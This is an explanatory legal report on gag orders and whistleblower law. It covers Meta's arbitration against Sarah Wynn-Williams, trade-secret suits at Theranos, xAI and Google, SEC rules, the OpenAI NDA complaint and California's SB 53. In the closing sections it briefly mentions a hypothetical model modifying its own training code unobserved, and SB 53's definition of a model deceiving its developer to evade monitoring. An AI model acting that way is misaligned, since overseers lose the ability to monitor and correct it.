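On 18 March Wynn-Williams asked the arbitrator to cancel his order. He refused on 31 March and suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe" because the legislators might repeat her allegations in public.

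Nine days later she testified before a Senate subcommittee and alleged that the company had worked with China on censorship. Meta said her testimony was false. It declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek penalties over it. The penalty requests in her filings concern public appearances in Britain, not the hearing.

Legislators' staff usually talk to a witness before a hearing to find out which questions to ask and which documents to request. If the arbitrator's view is right, a former employee under such an order might be able to testify at the hearing but not help staff prepare for it.

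### Why an arbitrator could do what a court might not

American courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional. They are especially wary when nobody has yet decided whether the speech is unlawful. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days unless there is good reason to extend it, but the order against Wynn-Williams has no such time limit.

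Meta mainly argues that Wynn-Williams consented. People can give up constitutional rights by contract, and in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers that had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret. The Court reasoned that the newspapers had placed the restriction on themselves. That reasoning helps Meta, but the source in *Cohen* sought damages after publication, not a ban on future speech. Wynn-Williams's lawyers also argue that a waiver of free speech requires clear and convincing evidence that it was knowing and voluntary, and that no tribunal has examined whether hers was.

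Wynn-Williams faces another difficulty because the First Amendment limits the government, and an arbitrator is a private person. Her lawyers reply that an arbitrator's order has no force until a court enforces it, and that court enforcement is government action. They cite *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing agreements that barred Black people from living in certain homes. Judges have rarely extended that decision to other private contracts.

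A better argument is based on the arbitration rules in Wynn-Williams's agreement, which let an arbitrator grant only relief "that would have been available" in court. If no court could have issued this order, the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave him. She can make this argument without showing that the Constitution binds arbitrators.

She has to frame it this way because courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only for a few reasons. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lists them:

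- Somebody obtained the decision by corruption, fraud or other improper means.
- The arbitrator was clearly biased or corrupt.
- The arbitrator seriously mishandled the procedure, for example by refusing to hear important evidence.
- The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties had given, or used them so badly that there was no definite decision.

The Supreme Court held in 2008 that parties cannot add to this list by contract, and in 2010 that even a serious legal error is not enough to overturn an award. Wynn-Williams therefore cannot win by showing that the arbitrator misread her promise. Her lawyers cite a case in which the federal appeals court for the western states struck down parts of an arbitrator's injunction. One part covered people outside the agreement, and another restrained competition more than California law allowed. That precedent gives her a real chance, though it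 did not concern speech.

Her challenge may also be too late, because the Act allows three months to contest a decision and she sued after 15. Her lawyers argue that the three months begin only with the final award. Courts usually wait for that award before reviewing anything, but the same appeals court has allowed earlier review of temporary orders that work like injunctions.

Meta gave up some of the privacy of arbitration by publishing the order on its own website. But the order prevented Wynn-Williams and her lawyers from responding publicly when Stone called her accusations false.

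Wynn-Williams lives in London, so Meta would need a British court to enforce an award against her there. Under the international convention on arbitration awards, that court could refuse if she had not received proper notice or if enforcement would offend British public policy. American courts could more easily reach the royalties that Macmillan owes her.

### What counts as promotion

The filings describe little enforcement for most of the first year. The two sides went into mediation, and Wynn-Williams accepted invitations to speak about subjects such as artificial intelligence and digital warfare. She told organisers beforehand that she could not mention Meta or the book.

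In March 2026 Meta complained of "flagrant violations" at events in Britain. One of its lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs. Meta did not produce evidence that Wynn-Williams had talked about the company or her memoir. It objected that other people had mentioned the book, sold it or used it in publicity. It asked for $1,500 for each violation, its legal fees and any income she had made from the events, including from book sales.

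The main arbitrator said on 12 March that Wynn-Williams could speak about her areas of expertise. On 22 April he warned that she was probably in breach if she chose to appear anywhere she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale and that her presence was likely to encourage sales. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a large literary event in Wales, he declined to say and left her to judge.

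The festival agreed not to sell the book. On 31 May Wynn-Williams sat on stage beside the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the academic Tim Wu and said nothing throughout the discussion. On 12 June Meta asked for further penalties, pointing out that the other panellists were critics of the company and that, according to press reports, the publicity had increased sales. It also wanted her to list her future public appearances.

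Meta's reading of "promotion" has some logic, because authors go to literary festivals partly to sell books, and a silent protest can sell more of them than a talk. But Wynn-Williams could not control what the other panellists said, and cancelling would have attracted attention too. Because she has to guess what the order covers, it also deters speech that it doesn't clearly forbid.

### What $50,000 a breach adds up to

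The penalties that Meta requested over the festival and other events are small beside the damages it claims under the contract:

| Alleged breaches | Liquidated damages at $50,000 each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 |
| 16 | $800,000, slightly more than her severance payment |
| 100 | $5 million |
| 2,220 | $111 million |

The technology writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers* that Zuckerberg was demanding $111 million. That sum is consistent with the contract, since it equals exactly 2,220 breaches at the contract's rate. But Wynn-Williams's complaint gives only the rate for each breach and refers to "untold millions". Her lawyers would have had good reason to quote a total of $111 million if Meta had named one, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

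The amount Wynn-Williams would owe depends heavily on how an arbitrator counts breaches. She would owe $50,000 if the whole book is one breach, but if each critical statement is a separate breach, a single chapter could cost her more than Facebook paid her.

California courts generally uphold liquidated damages unless the sum was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. Meta can argue that reputational harm is difficult to measure and that a senior executive accepted the figure. But the same $50,000 applies to a remark at dinner and an interview on national television, so it is hard to see it as an estimate of the harm. A total of $111 million, about 142 times her severance payment, would look much more like a punishment.

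Meta also wants compensatory damages, punitive damages and the proceeds of book sales that it attributes to her breaches. Liquidated damages normally replace compensation for the actual loss, and California generally does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract. The demand for proceeds resembles what the government won from Frank Snepp, but he lost only his earnings from his book, while Meta's claim could leave Wynn-Williams far poorer than if she had never written hers.

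### Meta's case

Meta's best argument is that Wynn-Williams accepted payment for her silence, kept the money and then published a book. A company loses what it paid for if the other side can ignore the agreement. If courts stopped enforcing such promises, employers might offer less severance. Wynn-Williams was also an experienced executive, and her own lawyers say she complied with the agreement for years before contesting it.

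The company also disputes her story. Stone said it had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and an investigation had found her allegations misleading and unfounded. She accuses Joel Kaplan, her former supervisor, of sexual harassment, and Facebook cleared him in July 2017. One of Meta's senior lawyers later told a senator that Wynn-Williams had never given investigators the evidence she was collecting. Meta says she hid the book project and avoided standard fact-checking.

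Wynn-Williams's complaint first asserts that Meta "does not and cannot deny the truth" of her disclosures, but later quotes several of the company's denials. The evidence about her job performance is mixed. She received the highest rating available to her in early 2016 and her lowest a year later, but the low rating came from Kaplan. No court or arbitrator has decided who is right, and Meta has not brought a defamation claim.

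After the Hay Festival, Meta said the restriction was "an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone". That is formally correct, but Meta applied for the order, asked for nearly all of its terms and could ask the arbitrator to lift it.

### The federal lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She asked the court to cancel the order, halt the arbitration, declare the severance agreement unenforceable and award her damages for lost work.

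To stop the arbitration, Wynn-Williams relies mainly on a 2022 law, the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act. It lets a person who alleges harassment reject an arbitration clause agreed before the dispute arose. A court, not the arbitrator, must decide whether the law applies. Her lawyers say that the dispute began in March 2025, when Meta acted against the book. Meta can argue that it began before she signed the agreement, because by her own account she was already in conflict with Kaplan in 2017 and the company was already investigating him. It can also argue that the case is about a broken promise, and that the book covers China and Myanmar as well as harassment.

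She also argues that Meta gave up the right to enforce the clauses. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate harassment claims. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. She says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. But the 2018 announcement was about claims that employees bring, and the 2022 statement was about employment agreements, not severance agreements that people had already signed.

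Two of her arguments challenge the whole contract. She says she signed under duress, having just lost her job while still dealing with complications from a nearly fatal childbirth. She also says Facebook broke the agreement first by withholding $310,953.19 in expenses. If that breach was serious enough, she no longer had a duty to stay silent. The expenses argument looks stronger, because a person who claims duress normally has to object reasonably soon. But the Supreme Court has held that an arbitrator generally decides challenges to a contract as a whole, so the judge may never rule on either argument unless the arbitration clause is found unenforceable.

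Other claims rest on labour and whistleblower laws. Federal labour law does not protect supervisors, so one claim requires her to argue that she had no real authority over hiring or discipline, despite her title of director.

At a hearing on 20 August, Wynn-Williams asked the judge to throw out the order. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000, Law360 reported. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. In late November, she gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and said she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny. This suggests neither the judge nor the arbitrator had lifted the restrictions by then, more than 20 months after the emergency order.

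### A bestseller whose author cannot discuss it

*Careless People* reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Wynn-Williams's lawyers credit both the story and Meta's attempt to silence her. The ranking shows that the arbitration order failed to keep her allegations from the public. It does not prove that the order increased sales, because nobody knows how many copies she would have sold with a normal book tour.

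The order has been much more effective against Wynn-Williams herself. She says she has turned down more than 200 invitations to speak about the book, as well as interviews with CNN, NPR and *The New York Times*. In April 2026 she declined to attend a gala that would have honoured her, because the organisers planned to give every guest a copy of the book. She earns part of her living from public speaking, and some organisers have withdrawn offers for events unconnected with Meta.

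In an essay for The Guardian that Wilkins quotes, Wynn-Williams wrote that she rehearses sentences before saying them and worries about "which word will produce the next legal letter". She also fears the case will bankrupt her. The broadcaster Emily Maitlis, who heard her speak, argued that Meta was trying to "erase her altogether" (Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis’s diary*). That is an overstatement, since her book is a bestseller, but it fairly describes Meta's objection to her sitting silently on a stage.

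The public has also lost out, because readers can find the allegations in Wynn-Williams's book and Meta's denials, but not her reply to the denials. In the Orwell lecture, she said that the technology industry "has learned to buy silence by contract" and argued that people inside AI companies need to be free to raise the alarm, but she could not use her own experience at Meta to explain why.

The book's success may also cost her more in the end, since Meta is claiming a share of the proceeds.

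## Trade-secret claims against insiders: Theranos and the AI companies

Meta could take Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration because she had signed a promise not to criticise it. A company can bring a trade-secret claim without such a promise, but only over a secret, not an opinion. In 2015, the blood-testing company Theranos threatened to bring such claims against two former employees who had reported wrongdoing. The best-known claims by AI companies since then have been about engineers accused of taking technology to a competitor.

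### What a company must prove

Federal trade-secret law is a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An owner suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act usually has three years from discovering the breach, and has to establish four things:

1. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify.
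2. The information has actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means.
3. The defendant misappropriated it, which means acquiring, disclosing or using it improperly.
4. It relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it.

An employee will usually find it hard to contest the third point, because disclosing something without consent is enough if the employee learned it under a duty of secrecy. The company doesn't have to show that the employee stole anything, took money or helped a rival.

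The second point gives an insider more to argue about. A new training method plainly has value to competitors, but it is less clear that a failed safety test does. The company could argue that a rival would save money by avoiding the same mistake, or would use the failure to win customers. The employee could answer that the result is worth hiding only because it is embarrassing. A 2016 amendment to the U.S. Code may help the employee a little, because the test is now whether people who could profit from the information know it, rather than whether "the public" does. A danger that every AI laboratory already understands is therefore hard to call a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

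### Orders before trial

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and then a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. The company normally has to show that it is likely to win and that money could not repair the harm. The court can forbid "actual or threatened" misappropriation and order steps to protect the secret, such as handing over files.

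To protect engineers who change jobs, Congress limited these injunctions. Under the U.S. Code, a judge may not stop someone from taking a new job, and may set conditions on that job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. The section on injunctions has no similar protection for an insider who wants to speak to the public.

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also order property seized without warning the person who holds it. The company must show, among other things, that the person would ignore an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material. Federal officers carry out the seizure, the company may not take part, and the court must normally hold a hearing within seven days. The company must post security and owes damages if the seizure was wrongful. An insider with copied test results on a home laptop could in theory face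 such an order.

The constitutional presumption against banning speech in advance helps outsiders more than employees. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website owner who had never worked for Ford from publishing its internal documents, although Ford had evidence that he had broken Michigan's trade-secret law. The employees who supplied the documents would have had a weaker case because they owed the company a duty of secrecy.

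### When it is a crime

Two federal offences cover the theft of trade secrets:

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person means to benefit | Anyone except the owner, economically | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Must the person intend or know of harm to the owner? | Yes | No |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
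| Maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million, or three times the secret's value if greater | $10 million, or three times the secret's value if greater |

Trade-secret theft carries a maximum prison sentence of ten years, the same as section 793 of the Espionage Act. Theft requires an intent to benefit someone economically, so a researcher who tipped off an investor betting against the company's shares would be in much more legal danger than one who only warned the public.

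### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Tyler Shultz, the grandson of board member and former secretary of state George Shultz, joined the company in 2013. American laboratories must check their accuracy by testing samples from an outside body the same way they test patients' blood. Tyler Shultz believed Theranos was reporting results from ordinary commercial machines for these checks and leaving out those from its own, less reliable device.

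In March 2014 Shultz used a false name to describe the practice to New York's health department, and an official replied that it sounded like a form of cheating. He also wrote to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy sent a scornful answer, and Shultz resigned in April. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory and had similar concerns, left around the same time.

Early in 2015 John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, contacted Shultz, who agreed to talk. Carreyrou later described what followed in the newspaper and in his book *Bad Blood* (2018). Theranos worked out that Shultz was a source. When he visited his grandfather's house to discuss this, two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs. They handed him a temporary restraining order, a notice to appear in court, and a letter threatening to sue him for breaking his duty of confidentiality. Private investigators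 followed him, and in the weeks after the visit the lawyers pressed him to sign a sworn statement and name the newspaper's other sources, which he refused to do.

Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers and considered selling their house. Theranos never went through with the lawsuit, so no court decided whether he had revealed a trade secret, but the family still paid the legal costs (*L* in the simple model of an insider's choice). An employee whose parents could not afford those costs might have had to sign.

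That June a man delivered a letter to Cheung in which the company's lawyers accused her of disclosing trade secrets and threatened to sue. She was staying at an address that hardly anyone knew, so she concluded that someone had been following her.

The threats did not work. Carreyrou had other sources, including a former director of the laboratory, and the newspaper published his first article in October 2015. In September 2015, Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors visited Theranos within days, and the agency reported in January 2016 that failings there put patients in immediate danger. It later revoked the laboratory's certificate. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial, and in January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. A judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

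Cheung's complaint was effective because the agency could enter and inspect the laboratory. A researcher worried about an unreleased AI model may have no comparable inspector to call. It is unclear how many other Theranos employees kept quiet because they feared a similar letter.

Holmes testified at her trial that Theranos was protecting a trade secret when it concealed its use of modified commercial machines. Prosecutors presented the same concealment as evidence of fraud. A company can sincerely regard a fact as a valuable secret even when that fact is what investors or patients most need to know.

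### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's complaint against Li (2025) describes him as one of its first 20 or so engineers, with access to all parts of its technology. That summer xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares. The company alleges that on 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he copied confidential files to his own storage. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. According to xAI, he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, then admitted it in a handwritten document with his lawyer present.

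A company that has helped an engineer sell $7 million of shares has less equity left to threaten, so a lawsuit becomes more useful. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing in early September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. But Li also faced a criminal investigation, and the lawyer feared that obeying parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself.

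xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. The judge refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

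In June the judge dismissed xAI's revised complaint and did not let xAI amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI has appealed, and in August it told the appeals court that she had set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

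A company therefore cannot sustain a trade-secret case merely by pointing out that several people left for the same rival. Its task is much easier against an individual whose copying it can trace.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

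In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as proof that he had stolen for China's benefit. Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the others. Chhabria found evidence that Ding had begun wanting to "make money off the Chinese government", but none that he meant to give it trade secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and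 feeble".

On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

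Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. He took thousands of pages for a business venture, and his prison term is less than a fifth of the 63 months that a government contractor received for giving classified material to The Intercept, though the two cases differ in many ways.

### Copying for a rival and copying for a reporter

xAI's suits and the Ding prosecution accused engineers of taking technology to a competitor or a new business, which is what trade-secret law is meant to prevent. None of these cases was about a public warning. Devin Kim, an xAI engineer who did raise safety concerns, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

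Even so, an insider considering a warning has reason to worry about how broadly companies define their secrets. In its complaint against Li, xAI asserted that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including training data, tuning methods and the standing instructions it gives its models. The company is also challenging a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing in part that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the opposing argument, that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

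xAI's contract with its staff covers even more. Its definition of confidential information includes anything non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. A poor safety result fits that description easily, so xAI could sue for breach of contract even if a court decided that the result was not a trade secret.

A whistleblower who wants to be believed may also need documents, and copying them looks much like the first step of a theft. xAI's contract requires departing staff to return and delete confidential material, and to give the company reasonably requested access to their personal systems so that it can check. Such an inspection could turn up messages to a journalist. Employees also agree that any breach, or threat of one, causes "immediate and irreparable injury", which would help the company seek an urgent injunction.

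But to win a trade-secret suit over a warning, a company has to maintain that the information is genuine, so it can hardly tell the public that the warning is false. Meta avoided this problem by relying on a non-disparagement promise. The court can also make a company that sues in bad faith pay the defendant's legal fees.

Few technology insiders have taken these risks. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professor Sonia Katyal, describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first to risk liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements. He had told journalists how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook data. The paper argues that secrecy around proprietary algorithms was blocking scrutiny of discrimination, and that better whistleblower protection could help.

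The effect on AI staff is probably strongest when a warning depends on documents or technical detail. A former researcher can say that a company is careless without revealing any trade secret, but outsiders will find that claim easier to dismiss than a test report.

### The immunity in section 1833(b)

When Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, it added an immunity so that employers could not "bully whistleblowers" with the threat of a trade-secret suit, in a phrase that the law firm Troutman quotes. It took effect in May 2016, a year after the lawyers confronted Shultz. A disclosure has to meet three conditions:

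1. The person must tell a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or an attorney.
2. The person must do so in confidence.
3. The only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person may also disclose a trade secret in documents filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding, but must file them under seal so that the public cannot read them. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, with similar precautions.

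Someone who qualifies is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law, criminal or civil. This immunity is wider in some respects than the exception it replaced, which, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, covered reports only to a government body with authority over the suspected violation. The immunity covers reports to any American official, so an employee who picks the wrong agency is still protected. But the wording does not mention foreign governments, so an American researcher who took a secret to Britain's AI Security Institute could not safely rely on it.

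The immunity applies only to trade-secret law. The company could still try to sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, though other laws may defeat that claim. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the company's claim, because the employee had not yet established why he took the documents, and ordered him to hand them over. According to Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the first employee to win the immunity was a dismissed manager who had passed company secrets to her attorney. Her case was easy because she had done so under a court order.

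Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts or refer there to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from the employee. It can still sue for its actual loss and ask for an injunction, so the penalty is mild for a company that mainly wants silence.

### Three disclosures

Suppose a researcher at an AI company learns a technical secret that suggests serious danger. Whether the immunity applies depends on what the company did and whom the researcher tells:

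| Disclosure | Permitted recipient? | In confidence? | Suspected violation of law? | Immune? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, reported to an agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful but dangerous experiment, reported to an agency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same experiment, reported to a newspaper | No | No | No | No |

In the first case, the company has told investors that its model passed a safety test, and the researcher confidentially sends the failed results to the securities regulator. The researcher is protected even if the suspicion of fraud turns out to be wrong, because the law requires only a suspected violation. But also sending a copy to a rival employer would undermine the researcher's claim that the only purpose was to report the suspected fraud.

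In the second case, suppose the company lets a model modify its own training code with nobody watching, and no law forbids this. The researcher reports it to an official in confidence but does not suspect a violation of law, so the immunity does not apply. British whistleblowing law might protect the same report.

The American researcher's safest first step may be to ask a lawyer whether the experiment is illegal. If the researcher really suspects it is, that conversation arguably counts as investigating a violation. The lawyer might find that the company misled its customers or broke one of the new AI safety laws, in which case a report to an agency would be protected. If the lawyer finds no violation, the researcher still knows something frightening and has no immunity for reporting it.

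The third disclosure would not qualify for immunity even if the experiment were illegal, because a newspaper is not a permitted recipient and publication is not confidential. The researcher would have to argue instead that the information was not a trade secret, or that the constitution protects its disclosure, and would have to pay lawyers in the meantime. It would be safer to leave out the technical details and say only that the company is taking reckless risks, unless the researcher has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

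## Laws that override promises of silence

The trade-secret immunity blocks one kind of lawsuit, and only when the report concerns a suspected violation of law. Other laws forbid a company to ask for a promise of silence, enforce it, or punish someone who breaks it. How much they help depends on whose speech they protect, who may receive the report, what it must be about, and what happens to a contract that conflicts with them.

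### Reports to the securities regulator

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, to protect and reward people who report fraud. The SEC brought in Rule 21F-17 in August 2011. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC's Focus on Whistleblower Protection Practices Continues* (2024), the rule forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to tell the SEC about a suspected breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against that person.

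The rule protects customers and investors as well as employees, but only when they talk to the SEC. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative, according to the National Law Review. Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Adviser/Broker-Dealer for Alleged Whistleblower Protection Rule Violations* called this the largest penalty for breaking the whistleblower rule alone. In another case, according to Foley & Lardner, several firms paid a combined $240,000 for barring clients from reporting to the SEC or state regulators.

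Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, reported that the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay a $148,000 penalty in May 2026. About 148 departing managers and staff had signed agreements that let them file a complaint with the SEC but made them give up any award for it. The SEC can pay an informant 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a large case, so the clause removed one reason to report. There was no sign that Foot Locker had enforced the clause or that it had stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC penalised the company for the wording alone, so employees don't have to break a clause to test it, but the penalty came to about $1,000 per agreement.

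An employee cannot sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the SEC's willingness to act. Ervine quotes a law firm's view that the current commission may bring fewer of these cases, though it will still pursue clear violations. The rule may also be open to challenge. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* points out that the statute behind it expressly prohibits only retaliation by employers, while the rule applies to anyone who impedes a report. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a company that fought a penalty instead of settling might win.

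### The complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024 "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted the agency to enforce its rules aggressively. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists what they alleged about OpenAI's agreements:

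- They made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- They required the company's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities.
- They obliged staff to keep violations confidential.
- They made staff give up whistleblower awards.

The exit papers Vox had published support the last allegation, because signers gave up such money much as Foot Locker's staff did. The papers support the first allegation less well, because they allowed reports to agencies. But the complaint also concerned other agreements, including those OpenAI used with people who still worked there.

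The SEC's whistleblower protection rule also applies to private companies, so OpenAI could not have relied on being private to avoid it. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing those terms did not address the complaint, because someone who is free to criticise a company may still have signed away the right to a whistleblower award. Luskin reports that the company later claimed to have corrected the agreements.

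Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s, then wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. Employees who had to ask permission would have identified themselves to the company before they could report anything to the government.

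The SEC has not announced a penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It rarely discusses investigations that end without a penalty, so outsiders cannot tell whether it looked into the complaint and dropped it. The complaint had a clearer effect in Congress, where Grassley cited his concerns about OpenAI's agreements when he introduced a bill the following year.

### Severance agreements and working conditions

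American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this right, applied it to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (372 NLRB No. 58) in February 2023. A Michigan hospital had permanently laid off 11 workers and offered them severance in exchange for promises not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The Board ruled that the hospital broke the law by offering an agreement with such broad promises, whether or not anyone signed it.

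Unusually, this protection lets employees take a dispute about their working conditions to a newspaper, as well as to colleagues, a union or the Board. Researchers who complained publicly that their team was too small to test models properly might qualify. A researcher warning that a model could help someone build a weapon probably would not, because the danger is to the public and has little to do with working conditions. Employees can also lose the protection if their statements are maliciously false or attack the company's products without any link to a labour dispute.

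Supervisors have no such right, even though the people who know most about a company's decisions are often supervisors. The law defines them as people who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. That definition would almost certainly have excluded Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran a research team at OpenAI.

The standing of the Board's *McLaren Macomb* decision is shaky. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital but did not endorse the Board's broader change to the law. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on the decision. Only the Board or a court can overturn the decision itself, but the withdrawal signaled that employers could expect less enforcement. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed two of Donald Trump's nominees, giving Republicans a majority on the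 Board. By custom the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes, and Republicans then had two.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not cover a firm that builds a dangerous model with less computation.

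The California law's special whistleblower protection extends only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". Under the *California Code, Labor Code*, these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The protection covers a safety researcher, but not an outside contractor, or a salesperson or data-centre technician who comes across the same evidence. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

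The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

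A model likely to cause 40 deaths would not meet that threshold. But the risk only has to be foreseeable and material, so a one-in-ten chance of disaster might well count in California, whereas a British tribunal might require the danger to be more likely than not.

Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report. The rest of the contract still applies, so an employee who repeats the warning on a podcast could breach a non-disparagement agreement.

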